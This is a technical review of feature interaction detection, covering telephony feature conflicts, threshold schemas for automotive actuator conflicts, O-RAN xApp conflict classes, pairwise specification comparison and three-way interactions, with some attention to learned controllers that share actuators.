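# Feature interaction detection and conflicts between learned controllers that share an actuator

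## What is a feature interaction?

A feature interaction occurs when one feature of a system changes the behaviour of another. The term comes from telephony, where a feature is a function added to the basic telephone service, such as call forwarding or voice mail. Engineers usually develop and test features separately, and an interaction becomes a problem when each feature works correctly alone but the combination does not. The same problem occurs in cars, smart homes, website plugins and mobile networks. Machine learning researchers also use the term, for the way input variables combine inside a model. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) warns against confusing the two meanings.

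### Examples from telephony

Call waiting lets a subscriber who is already on the phone hear a tone and switch to a new caller. Call forwarding on busy sends new callers to another number while the line is in use. If a subscriber has both features and a new call comes in while they are talking, both features apply to that call, and using either one defeats the other. Either way, the subscriber does not get what they expected, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) note in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field's first decade.

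Interactions can also involve several people. Subscriber A has originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to listed numbers, and C is on the list. Subscriber B forwards calls to C when busy. A calls B, who is on the phone. If the network forwards the call, A reaches C, which the screening should have prevented. If it does not, B's forwarding fails. Nobody subscribes to both features, and the two may run in different parts of the network at different stages of the call. Calder and colleagues consider such cases very difficult to detect.

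*Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) shows that screening and forwarding conflict whichever one the network processes first. If screening comes first, a teenager can get around a parental block by setting the forbidden number as the forwarding target and then calling home. If forwarding comes first, someone who has blocked long-distance calls and later forwards incoming calls to a friend in a neighbouring town finds that the network blocks them all. According to Bredereke, both failures occur because screening relies on a fixed notion of who the called person is, and forwarding changes that notion.

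Other interactions come from a shortage of signals. An ordinary telephone has twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, describes the "flash", a brief press of the hook switch. With three-way calling, a flash gives a dial tone for another call or adds a person to the conversation. With call waiting, it swaps the active caller with the one on hold. A subscriber with both features cannot signal which meaning they intend, so networks usually switched one feature off.

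### A general test

Calder and colleagues describe a test that underlies many of the formal methods in this field. It distinguishes a feature F from the property φ that F should guarantee. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and ⊕ means running features together on the same basic service.

1. Write down a property for each feature. For A's screening (F1), φ1 could be "A is never connected to C". For B's forwarding (F2), φ2 could be "a call that arrives while B is busy goes to C".
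2. Check that each feature works alone: F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2.
3. Combine the features and ask whether F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2, that is, whether the combination satisfies both properties.
4. If the answer is no, there is an interaction.

In the three-party example, the two properties conflict when A calls B while B is busy, because φ2 requires a connection between A and C and φ1 forbids it. No reprogramming can satisfy both, so somebody has to decide which property to give up. Some interactions are easier to resolve. Bredereke describes one between a credit card calling service, in which "#" ends the current call and starts another, and a voice mail service, in which "#" lets the owner log in. The two goals are compatible and only the signal is ambiguous. One calling card company solved the problem by making customers hold the button down for two seconds.

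The third step is necessary because adding a feature can make a previously true property false. A new telephone feature nearly always modifies the original service, whereas a new axiom in ordinary logic never invalidates an old theorem. Calder and colleagues call this problem non-monotonicity and regard it as a central difficulty.

The test has two practical limits. First, it finds only violations of properties that somebody has written down. Engineers can instead search the combined system for general symptoms of trouble, such as deadlock, in which every component waits for another, or non-determinism, in which the same event can lead to different responses. Calder and colleagues suggest that this search may be better suited to interactions that nobody predicted. Second, the number of states grows so quickly when engineers combine features that only a few of the approaches in the review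 could check all of them.

### Wanted interactions, conflicts and faults

A negative answer to the test does not always mean that something is wrong. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives the example of "busy treatments", which are features that respond to a busy line by forwarding the call, interrupting the person called, trying again later or offering voice mail. Each has an enabling condition and a priority, and the system carries out only the enabled treatment with the highest priority. A low-priority treatment will therefore sometimes do nothing even though its own description calls for action. Designers want this because it lets them add a new treatment without rewriting the conditions of all the old ones. Call waiting and call forwarding are both busy treatments, so the clash in the opening example becomes a wanted interaction once someone chooses a priority that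 subscribers accept.

Whether an interaction is good or bad sometimes depends on facts outside the software. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. With the same features and settings, Alice's calls should go on to Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, but they should stop at Bob's phone if Alice is borrowing his office while he is on holiday.

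Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, analysed the driving dynamics and driver assistance software of a future BMW. They counted a dependency wherever a function of one feature sent data to a function of another. They found 1,451 dependencies among 94 features, and only 9 features had none. Four of the company's experts reviewed a sample and had not known about 58% of the dependencies in it, though they could usually find a sensible explanation for them. Many of the dependencies are probably deliberate, so these figures are a poor measure of the number of conflicts, but they do show how much the developers would have to check. They also leave out features that influence each other only through the car's motion.

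A conflict between features also differs from a fault inside one of them. Juarez Dominguez (2012), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, discusses a central locking system in which one function unlocks the doors after a collision, so that passengers can get out and paramedics can get in, and another keeps them locked to protect the occupants and their belongings. A thief can open a parked car by hitting it in the front. Neither function has malfunctioned, and testing either one more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem. Juarez Dominguez argues that failure modes and effects analysis, a standard safety technique in which engineers examine how individual components can fail, misses interactions for the same reason.

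### Detection, resolution and avoidance

Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, divided existing approaches into avoidance, detection and resolution, and later researchers have largely kept this division. Avoidance means designing the system so that the interaction cannot arise, for instance by restricting what each feature may change. Detection means finding out that an interaction exists and where. Resolution means removing or reducing its harmful effects, for example by giving one feature priority, switching one off or ending the call.

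An arbiter is a component that decides which feature's command takes effect. *Feature interaction arbitrator* (1994), a patent by Manabe and Yabe, describes an early one for telephone switches, which identifies and resolves clashes such as the one between call waiting and call forwarding on a busy line.

Juarez Dominguez argues that detection should come first and be thorough. Suppose a car has one feature that brakes to prevent collisions and another that pulls over to let an ambulance pass. An engineer finds a case in which collision avoidance requests hard braking and the other feature requests soft braking, so the engineer gives collision avoidance precedence. This rule makes things worse in a case the engineer has not seen, in which collision avoidance requests soft braking and the other feature requests firmer braking. Preventing interactions by design has a similar weakness, because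 a designer must already know the possible interactions to exclude them, and new kinds of feature keep appearing.

Methods also differ in when engineers apply them. Offline methods work on requirements, designs or code before the features run. Online methods work on the running system, in a test laboratory or in live use. Hybrid methods combine the two, for example by collecting information about each feature in advance and using it at run time.

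Offline methods give people time to think about a solution and change the design, but their results concern a model, which may differ from the real system. Online methods work on the real system and can handle features that did not exist when it was designed. However, they slow the system down and must settle each conflict immediately, often with little information. Many of the telephone systems that Calder and colleagues reviewed simply ended the call. The reviewers thought this could be reasonable because losing one call matters little and a better solution might take more computation than it was worth, but a car moving at speed has no equally harmless fallback.

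### From telephone exchanges to cars

Telephone features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the exchanges. According to *About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's website, engineers recognised in the early 1980s that interactions were a serious problem, but Bredereke dates this to near the end of that decade. A series of international workshops began in 1992. In 1993, Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues published *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, a collection of examples, sorted by cause, that became a standard reference. Bredereke later found, in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions*, that 8 of the 22 examples also involved users losing track of the telephone's state.

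The main difficulty was the number of features and the speed at which companies added them. Griffeth and Lin (1993) observed in *Extending telecommunications systems* that checking one pair of simple features can be easy. But *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Griffeth examined the 28 pairs formed by 8 common telephone features and found 37 specified interactions, spread across 20 of the pairs. By 2002, according to Bredereke, switching systems had hundreds of features. Three hundred features would form 44,850 pairs, and some interactions appear only when three features are combined.

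The opening of telephone markets to competition made the problem worse, because different companies now supplied features for the same network and kept the details private. Calder and colleagues concluded that interactions between different companies' services could be handled only at run time, by methods that need no detailed knowledge of those services. They also reported that most experiments had used interactions the researchers already knew about, and that few methods had reached working networks. Formal methods had greatly improved understanding of the problem but had not solved it.

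The problem later appeared in cars for similar reasons. Carmakers have long bought most parts from suppliers, which worked well while the parts were mechanically independent. Juarez Dominguez explains that suppliers now also deliver software, often with only a "black box" specification of its external behaviour, and the carmaker has to make it all work together. Steering, braking and engine power once responded only to the driver, but several software features can now command them too, sometimes at once. A combination such as more throttle and a sharp turn could roll the car over.

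In some respects the car is an easier case. The manufacturer knows the full set of features when the car is sold, there is only one copy of each, and the devices they control have a known range of settings. Juarez Dominguez therefore considers offline checking promising for cars. But the conflicts happen in the physical world, where features can affect each other without exchanging data. Kästner and colleagues give a household example: warm air from a heater passes a ceiling fan and leaves through a window that a third device has opened. To predict the room temperature, the designer of any one device would need to know about the others and the layout of the house.

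### Controllers and learned policies

In a car or a mobile network, the features most relevant to this report are controllers, which read the state of a system, usually through sensors, and issue commands. An actuator is the device or setting that the commands change, such as a brake, a steering motor or the transmission power of a radio mast. An actuator is shared when more than one controller can command it.

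A specification states what a component must do and what it assumes about its surroundings. It may be a mathematical formula or a paragraph in a manual. Kästner and colleagues point out that most specifications in ordinary software are informal and incomplete, and that some exist only in developers' heads. Engineers can still work with them because, when a dispute arises, someone can in principle say what the correct output would be.

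A learned policy is a controller that developers train rather than write by hand. Training adjusts a mapping from observations to commands until it performs well on some measure, such as fuel saved or data delivered. The developers know that measure and can test the policy in as many situations as they like, but they cannot list what it will do in every situation. This lack of knowledge goes further than the secrecy between competing telephone companies, each of which still had people who knew how its own service worked.

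Learned policies can interact in the same way as hand-written features. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe a mobile network in which one controller uses more resources to increase throughput, while another makes fewer resources available to save energy. Each decision may be reasonable given its controller's objective, but together they can degrade the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that robustness tests, proofs about restricted models and runtime monitoring are useful safety evidence, but that none of them automatically implies that the complete system is safe.

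The general test is therefore still the right one for learned controllers, but it is harder to carry out because it requires a property for each component and a way to examine what the components do together. Telephone and car engineers developed methods that meet these requirements in different ways. The question is how much of these methods still works when no one can write down everything a component will do.

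## When do two commands to one actuator conflict?

The general test needs a written property for every feature. For features that control a car's motion, engineers can instead define a conflict by the commands the features send. Juarez Dominguez proposed such a definition after visiting General Motors, where engineers met to list the scenarios in which they thought features would interact unsafely. Such a list may be incomplete, and engineers have to revise it when a feature changes. The actuators change much less between projects, and there are only 10 to 20 of them, according to *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain* (Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce, 2008).

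To apply the definition, engineers need to supply the names of the actuators, the groups of actuators that affect the same physical quantity, and the thresholds above which requests contradict each other. For example, brake and throttle both affect the car's speed, while throttle and steering both affect its position. A program can then generate the properties for any pair of features, whatever their purpose.

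### Four kinds of conflict in a car

The definition consists of four templates, or schemas, each stating that a certain conflict never happens. In the formulas below, X and Y are the values that features request for two actuators, v is a value threshold and τ is a time threshold. G means "at every step of every possible run", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

- Same actuator, immediate: G ¬(|X₁ − X₂| > v). Two features never make requests to one actuator in the same step that differ by more than v.
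- Conflicting actuators, immediate: G ¬(X > v_X ∧ Y > v_Y). Two features never make strong requests in the same step to two actuators that affect the same quantity.
- Same actuator, temporal: G ¬(|X − X_last| > v ∧ t_now − t_last < τ). A request never differs by more than v from the previous request to that actuator if less than τ has passed between them.
- Conflicting actuators, temporal: G ¬(X > v_X ∧ Y_last > v_Y ∧ t_now − t_last < τ). A strong request to one actuator never follows within τ of a strong request to the other.

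In practice, experts on the car would choose the thresholds. Juarez Dominguez used the values below for a case study. Brake and throttle requests range from 0 to 100, and steering is −1 for right, 0 for centre and 1 for left.

| Requests | Immediate conflict |
|---|---|
| Brake and brake | They differ by more than 30 |
| Throttle and throttle | They differ by more than 20 |
| Steering and steering | They differ by more than 1 |
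| Brake and throttle | Brake is above 40 and throttle is above 30 |
| Throttle and steering | Throttle is above 40 and steering is above 0 |

Suppose one feature requests a braking force of 10 and another requests 60. The requests conflict because they differ by 50. Requests of 45 and 60 would not conflict, since they differ by only 15. Features can also conflict when they command different actuators. If one requests a braking force of 45 and another requests a throttle of 35, each actuator receives only one request, but the features conflict because both values are above their thresholds and push the car's speed in opposite directions.

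The temporal schemas are necessary because actuators take time to respond. One feature might request full throttle (100), and another might request 10 in the next step, while the throttle is still opening. The immediate schema does not apply because the requests occur in different steps, but they differ by 90 and conflict if one step is shorter than the time threshold. Similarly, a throttle request of 35 can conflict with a braking request of 45 made a moment earlier.

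Juarez Dominguez checked only immediate conflicts and left temporal ones to future work. The temporal formula for a single actuator compares a request with the last value that any feature requested, so it also treats a sharp change in one feature's own requests as a conflict. Engineers would have to record which feature made each request to exclude such cases.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts in mobile networks

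Mobile network engineers have a similar classification. The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to it by radio. Under the Open RAN (O-RAN) architecture, operators can control this part with applications from different suppliers. One type of application, the xApp, adjusts settings such as transmission power or antenna tilt in near real time, typically every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. These settings correspond to a car's actuators. Operators judge the results by key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the share of calls that drop.

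The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. In a direct conflict, xApps request different settings for the same parameter. According to the O-RAN Software Community, a conflict manager can observe these conflicts directly. In an indirect conflict, xApps change different parameters that affect the same KPI. In an example from *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), one xApp changes the antenna tilt to improve coverage but thereby raises the rate of dropped calls, which another xApp is trying to reduce.

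There is less agreement about implicit conflicts. Wadud and colleagues consider the official definitions unclear and find the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts particularly hard to understand. In their own example, one xApp pushes users from a crowded cell to its neighbours, while another reduces the neighbours' transmission power to save energy. The users who move get a poor signal, and more handovers fail. Other researchers draw the line in different places:

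- In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), implicitly conflicting xApps pursue different KPIs through different parameters, but one parameter influences the other.
- In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026), the xApps have no parameters or declared KPIs in common, yet running them together breaks a performance requirement.
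- In *ZODIAC* (2026), each xApp meets its own constraints, but together they break a hidden constraint on the whole system.
- Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, use the term for an observed effect on a KPI that does not appear in the list of known effects.

Under the last of these definitions, the class of a conflict between xApps depends on which effects engineers have listed. If they add the missing effect, the same conflict counts as indirect.

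Direct conflicts correspond to the immediate schema for a single actuator, with a threshold of zero. Indirect conflicts correspond to the schemas for conflicting actuators, with a KPI in place of the car's speed. The main difference is that the car schemas compare commands, whereas an engineer usually has to look at the KPI to confirm an indirect conflict.

The car schemas do not cover implicit conflicts. The program generates no property for a pair of actuators unless someone has recorded that they affect the same quantity. The O-RAN classes depend on what the xApps share, not on when they act, so they have no equivalent of the temporal schemas. Timing still matters in these networks. Wadud and colleagues point out that slower applications, called rApps, may change a setting only once an hour, so two control loops can adjust the same parameter at very different rates. A time threshold that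 suits two xApps would miss most of these cases.

Some conflicts also arise only when several requests are added together. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) studied a cell where one xApp divides the capacity into three slices, each serving a group of users. Another application guarantees individual phones a minimum share of the cell's capacity. In their test, three phones were each guaranteed 40%. Any two of these guarantees fit within the cell's capacity, but all three add up to 120%.

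The car schemas would miss this because they compare two features at a time. Juarez Dominguez argues that checking pairs is enough for cars because one safety feature's output never directly activates another feature. That argument does not apply to a limited resource that several controllers use up together.

### False alarms

Two controllers can share an actuator without ever sending it incompatible commands. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* treats any two xApps that control the same parameter as being in direct conflict, whatever values they request. This definition is useful for finding pairs to examine more closely, but it is too broad to identify actual conflicts. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues rejected a similar approach for cars because two features that can use the same actuator may never do so at the same time.

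*IoTC2* (Al Farooq, Al-Shaer and colleagues, 2018) goes almost as far for smart buildings. It defines a conflict as any case where two controllers trigger the same actuator at the same time, even if they request the same action. The reason given is that if a smoke detector and a water leak detector sound the same alarm, people cannot tell which danger they face. This makes sense for an alarm, but under the same rule two features in a car would conflict if both requested a braking force of 60.

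Even opposite commands can be harmless. In their paper on conflict triage, Wadud and colleagues consider one xApp that requests 1 decibel (dB) more transmission power and another that requests 1 dB less. The requests cancel out, so the signal should stay the same. Suppose the signal must be at least −95 dBm (−90 is stronger than −95) and predictions may be wrong by 3.36 dB. At −90 dBm, the signal exceeds the minimum by more than the possible error, so the operator can safely ignore the disagreement. At −102 dBm, the signal is already too weak, and blocking the request for less power would help.

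In one simulated run with 400 such conflicts, the method passed the commands unchanged in 19, deferred them in 101 and intervened in 280. Probably more than 19 of the conflicts were harmless, because the method passes commands unchanged only when the signal would remain adequate even after a large prediction error.

The results of Sinha and colleagues also show why a count of conflicts is a poor measure of harm. Their detector reported a direct conflict whenever a phone's guarantee exceeded the share assigned to its slice, and it logged 147 conflicts in about 17 minutes. But the guarantees were fixed at 40%, and the slicing xApp could never give a slice more than 39%. The condition therefore held whenever the guarantees were in force, and the count depended mainly on the detector's rule of logging the same conflict at most once every 20 seconds. A guarantee above the limit may not have harmed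 users at all, because the radio equipment did not enforce the slice limits strictly. During one part of the run, slices used more than their assigned share in 39% of the measurements.

Whether a disagreement matters often depends on the situation. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh note in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) that xApps can pass the required tests before deployment and still conflict when network conditions change. For cars, Juarez Dominguez suggests making the thresholds depend on the environment, for example by tolerating larger differences at low speeds.

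### Missed conflicts

High thresholds reduce false alarms but can hide dangerous cases. In the ambulance example, the danger was that soft braking for collision avoidance would override firmer braking by the other feature. That example was meant to show the need for thorough detection, but it stayed below the brake threshold of 30 used in the case study by Juarez Dominguez. The case study reported only one combination of braking requests for these two features, in which collision avoidance brakes hard and the other feature brakes softly.

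The steering threshold has a simpler flaw. The rule for throttle and steering applies only when steering is above 0, which means a left turn, so it misses strong acceleration during a right turn. The case study therefore found a conflict between cruise control and lane guidance only when lane guidance was steering left. Engineers could fix this by ignoring the sign of the steering value, but Juarez Dominguez considers it an unsolved problem in general to choose thresholds that catch every dangerous interaction.

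A series of small disagreements can also escape detection. Suppose two features alternately command the throttle, one always requesting 40 and the other 55. Successive requests differ by 15, which is below the threshold of 20, so neither the immediate nor the temporal schema applies. The throttle still moves back and forth for as long as both features are active. Network controllers also produce such oscillation, and Wadud and colleagues cite a test in which it halved throughput.

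One remedy is to count how often a setting changes. Sinha and colleagues report an implicit conflict, in their own sense of the term, when a slice's target changes at least four times within a set period. This would catch the oscillating throttle, however small the steps, but it can also produce false alarms. Only one xApp set these targets in their experiment, so the 11 episodes they found may just be that xApp responding to changes in traffic.

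Commands that agree can still cause trouble if they change a value by a given amount instead of setting it. Repeating a request for a braking force of 60 makes no difference, but repeating a request to raise the temperature by 10 degrees doubles the increase. Al Farooq and colleagues describe a sensor that reports a temperature of 60°F twice within 30 seconds. The controller raises the temperature by 10 degrees each time, and the room ends up at 80°F. A rule that only checks whether commands differ would not detect this problem.

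Finally, a conflict may involve a quantity that nobody has listed. Al Farooq and colleagues allow for indirect effects, such as the influence of temperature on humidity, but someone has to enter each dependency. The car schemas have the same limitation, and they include no model of how the car moves that might reveal a missing dependency. Monitoring KPIs can expose an unlisted effect after it occurs, if it changes something the operator measures.

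### Why the definition suits learned policies but not telephony

Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues doubt that their definition would work for telephone features. Almost all conflicts between these features concern a single "actuator", the route of a call, which can take an unlimited number of values. Subscribers can also change their settings at any time, so engineers do not know the possible values in advance. Thresholds would make little sense, because one phone number is not "too far" from another in the way that a braking force of 10 is too far from 60. In the call screening example, connecting A to C is wrong only because C is on A's list, and the command to connect them does not include that information.

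Learned policies that control a car or a radio network do not have this problem. Training changes how a policy chooses its commands, but the brake still accepts values from 0 to 100. Engineers can therefore use the same definition of conflict for a neural network and a hand-written program, and keep it when a supplier retrains the network. The detector built by Sinha and colleagues needs only a log of each command's time, source, target and requested value. This is very useful in mobile networks, where most xApps are not open source, according to Wadud and colleagues.

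A threshold of zero is impractical for learned policies. Two policies that output continuous values will rarely choose exactly the same number, so a detector would report a conflict even between braking requests of 59.9 and 60.

Developers also cannot use a definition based on commands to predict which commands the controllers will send. Juarez Dominguez used model checking to show before deployment that two features never conflict. This method required a complete design model of each feature, and developers of a learned policy usually have no such model.

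## What can be found by comparing specifications in pairs?

Engineers can look for conflicts before any feature runs by comparing the features' specifications two at a time. They need a written description of each feature, but no code or prototype. The comparison takes little work, so engineers often use it to decide which pairs to check with more demanding methods.

### The procedure

An engineer first writes each feature as one or more rules. A rule has a trigger (the event that sets it off), a precondition (what else must be true at that moment) and an effect (what the feature then changes). Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini (2017), in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, merge the trigger and the precondition into a single condition C. They write a feature as F = ⟨C, [A]⟩, where A is a sequence of actions. Their example is a metro train with features such as these:

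| Feature | Condition | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency handle | Someone has pulled the handle | Apply the emergency brake |
| Tunnel | The train is in a tunnel | Disable the emergency brake |
| Fire alarm | A sensor detects smoke | Raise the alarm |
| Fire braking | The alarm is on and the train is running | Apply the emergency brake |
| Station doors | The train is at a station | Open the doors |
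| Station danger | The train is at a station and there is danger there | Close the doors and leave |

The tunnel feature exists because safety rules forbid stopping in a tunnel, even during a fire. The engineer then takes each pair of features in turn:

1. Ask whether both conditions can hold at the same time. If they contradict each other, the pair is safe.
2. If both can hold, ask whether running one feature makes the other's condition false.
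3. Ask whether the two possible orders lead to contradictory results.
4. If the answer to step 2 or step 3 is yes, pass the pair on for closer analysis.

Step 3 flags the emergency handle and the tunnel feature. If a passenger pulls the handle in a tunnel, the brake ends up on or off depending on which feature acts last. Step 2 flags the two station features, because the rule for opening the doors no longer applies once the train has left. The designers presumably want the train to leave, so closer analysis should clear this pair. The fire alarm and the tunnel feature pass every step because they change different things.

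Two unrelated triggers can be active at the same time. Al Farooq and colleagues describe a building where one rule stops controlling the temperature after 6 pm and another adjusts the thermostat when someone moves in a room. Both rules apply when somebody works late. An engineer who compared only rules with the same trigger would miss this conflict.

### A telephone example

Telephone features need a more detailed description because they respond differently at different stages of a call. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, describe each feature as a table. Each row starts from a state of the feature and an input, and gives the resulting output and new state. It may also give assertions, which are facts or requirements that the feature records about the call. The table for originating call screening looks roughly like this, without the rows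 for hanging up:

| State | Input | Output | New state | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The network has analysed the dialled number | None | Testing | None |
| Testing | The number is on the list | Stop the call | Inactive | The number failed |
| Testing | The number is not on the list | Let the network choose a route | Inactive | The number passed; the caller may reach only numbers that passed |

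Suppose A's screening list contains C, and B forwards all calls to C. A dials B.

1. Screening tests B's number, which is not on the list. It records that B passed and that A may reach only numbers that have passed.
2. Screening becomes inactive, and the call goes to B.
3. B's forwarding feature places a second call to C, joins the two calls and records a connection between A and C.
4. The requirement from step 1 now calls for a record that C passed. There is no such record, so the engineer has found an interaction.

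The recorded requirement is essential because screening has already finished when forwarding acts, so comparing the features active at any one moment would miss the conflict.

Braithwaite and Atlee call this an assertion invalidation. It is one of four classes of interaction that their method covers:

| Class | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call control | Two active features of one subscriber wait for the same input | Call waiting and three-way calling both respond to a flash |
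| Resource contention | Two features of one subscriber claim something only one can use | Call waiting and three-way calling both need the subscriber's only bridge, a piece of switching hardware |
| Information invalidation | One feature changes a value that another then uses | Number blocking hides the caller's number from the number display |
| Assertion invalidation | A later event breaks a requirement that a feature recorded | Forwarding connects A to a number that screening never tested |

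Not all of these examples are faults. Number blocking is meant to prevent the number display. Braithwaite and Atlee point out in a footnote that the clash over the flash cannot happen, because the shortage of bridges already prevents a subscriber from using both features at once.

To find these interactions, an engineer must trace the two tables together through the stages of a call, and one pair may need several traces. If both features work on incoming and outgoing calls, there are four arrangements for a single subscriber and two more when the features belong to different people. If one feature places a new call, there can be eight. Braithwaite and Atlee expected the traces to be short because most features have few states. Even call waiting, which they considered complex, has only six states per call. They had worked out the algorithms but not yet automated them.

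The method also cannot find errors in a feature's implementation or race conditions, in which the result depends on small differences in timing, because the tables do not cover them.

### Comparing requirements alone

Engineers can also compare only the properties that the features should guarantee, ignoring how the features work. They check whether any sequence of events could satisfy all the properties together. If none could, the requirements are inconsistent and no implementation can meet them.

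The two properties from the general test, "A is never connected to C" and "a call that arrives while B is busy goes to C", contradict each other only once the engineer adds the assumption that A calls B while B is busy. Without that assumption, a program would report that the requirements are consistent, because both are true if A never makes such a call.

Calder and colleagues list seven approaches of this kind, using various logics. Four look for inconsistency, and the others look for related faults, such as requirements that no system can satisfy. A program does the reasoning in nearly all of them. This kind of check needs no description of a feature's inner workings, so engineers could in principle apply it to a supplier's secret code or a learned policy.

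Comparing requirements can miss conflicts because compatible requirements can still lead to incompatible behaviour. The calling card and voice mail services that both used the "#" button had compatible goals, so checking the goals alone would not reveal the conflict. *Automata-Theoretic vs. Property-Oriented Approaches for the Detection of Feature Interactions in IN* therefore recommends checking both properties and models of behaviour.

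### Filtering

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of features. A set of *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Twenty features therefore have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and adding one more feature creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples. The 300 features of a large telephone switch would have about 4.5 million triples.

Even the pairs are too numerous to study in detail, so engineers often filter them first with a quick test that discards pairs unlikely to conflict. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because the later analysis will remove them. For example, a search for features that influence the same actuator is too broad to identify actual conflicts in a car, but it could still serve as a filter. Wrongly discarding a pair is much worse, since nobody will look at it again. This search would wrongly discard a pair in which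 one feature only brakes and the other only accelerates, unless someone had recorded that both affect the car's speed.

There is little published evidence on how well filters work. Of the 18 software engineering approaches that Calder and colleagues tabulate, 7 use filtering, and only 2 of those had been tried at industrial scale. One used tables of interactions and the other diagrams of how features respond to events. The review gives no figures for how many pairs these filters removed or how many real interactions they lost. It also mentions P509, a European telecommunications project that proposed a three-stage process of filtering, detection and then solution, but published no experimental results for it.

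Calder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filtering had become the preferred framework. They say many people in the field accepted that automated methods were suitable only for guiding a thorough manual analysis.

### What the contests found

Two contests allowed researchers to compare detection methods on the same features. Six contestants entered the first, in 1998, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They had five months to analyse ten telephone features, which form 45 pairs. The organisers then added two features, and the contestants had about two weeks to analyse the 21 new pairs.

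*Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes the winning entry, for which du Bousquet's team ran random tests on the combined features instead of comparing specifications directly. However, the tests could reveal only violations of properties the team had written for each feature, so they depended on the specifications much as a direct comparison does.

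The team reported 83 interactions. The contest committee considered 14 of them invalid, and the team missed 19 that the committee considered valid. The committee's list contained the interactions its members believed to exist, so these figures measure agreement with experts, who may have missed some themselves.

Du Bousquet attributes most of the errors to the properties. For example, the Teen Line feature restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should not have to pay for any calls during those hours. Call forwarding can create such a charge, so the team reported an interaction, but the committee did not consider the rule about charges a requirement.

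The missed interactions had a similar cause. For most features, hanging up ends the call, but with call waiting it may not, because another caller may still be on hold. The informal descriptions did not define the end of a call, so the team wrote no property about it and could not detect the interactions that depended on it.

### Are pairs enough?

The second contest, in 2000, raised the question of whether three features can conflict when no two of them do. Fantechi and colleagues report that the participants distinguished "true" three-way interactions, which require all three features, from those that reduce to a conflict between two. The contest papers claimed that no true three-way interactions exist, but offered no proof.

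Juarez Dominguez argues that comparing features in pairs is enough to find conflicts among a car's active safety features. These features have independent inputs, usually run on separate hardware and do not communicate directly. The output of one never directly enables another. A third feature therefore cannot create a conflict between two features that would not otherwise conflict.

The word "directly" matters because the features do affect each other through the car's motion. For example, one feature may accelerate the car, and another may then read the higher speed and start to brake. The argument still holds because Juarez Dominguez places no restrictions on the car's motion when comparing two features. The comparison covers every speed and position in the model, including those that a third feature might have caused. As a result, some of the conflicts it finds may require a combination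 of speed and position that never occurs on the road.

One telephone feature can enable another. *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence*, by Kawauchi and Ohta, describes how this can lead to a conflict, as summarised by Juarez Dominguez. Two features would conflict if both ran, but something blocks one of them. For example, terminating call screening may refuse calls from certain numbers, so a feature that would act on such a call never starts. The conflict appears when a third feature produces an output that lets the blocked feature run.

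Kawauchi and Ohta applied their detection system to 120 combinations of 12 services and found 82 three-way interactions in 42 of the combinations. Twelve services form 220 triples, so they did not test every triple. In *An Algorithm for Detecting 3-Way Feature Interactions* (2004), they describe their algorithm as heuristic, so it may miss some interactions.

The metro train shows why researchers can disagree about such cases. Suppose a sensor detects smoke in a tunnel. The fire alarm feature raises the alarm, fire braking responds by applying the emergency brake, and the tunnel feature disables that brake. If the train had only fire braking and the tunnel feature, nothing would raise the alarm and the conflict would never occur, so it seems to need three features. But the procedure described above finds the conflict by comparing two, because it checks only whether the alarm can be on while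 the train is running in a tunnel, not what turned the alarm on.

Fantechi and colleagues prove that this works for any three features written as condition-action rules. Suppose all three can run in some state and a conflict arises. There are two possibilities:

- One feature cannot run because its condition has become false. The feature that ran just before it made the condition false, so those two conflict.
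- All three features run, but two different orders lead to contradictory results, such as the brake being on in one and off in the other. One feature must apply the brake and another must release it, so those two conflict.

The proof also covers features that cannot all run at the start. Suppose one feature needs a door to be open, a second needs it to be closed, and a third closes it. The third feature enables the second but disables the first, so the first and third already conflict as a pair.

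This result and the findings of Kawauchi and Ohta are probably compatible, because "checking a pair" means something different in each. If engineers run only two features at a time, a feature that needs a third to enable it stays inactive, so they have to check triples as well. If they instead consider every state in which both features' conditions hold, pairs are enough, but some of the conflicts they find may be impossible in practice. For 20 features, the first method takes 1,330 comparisons, and the second takes 190 but produces more false alarms.

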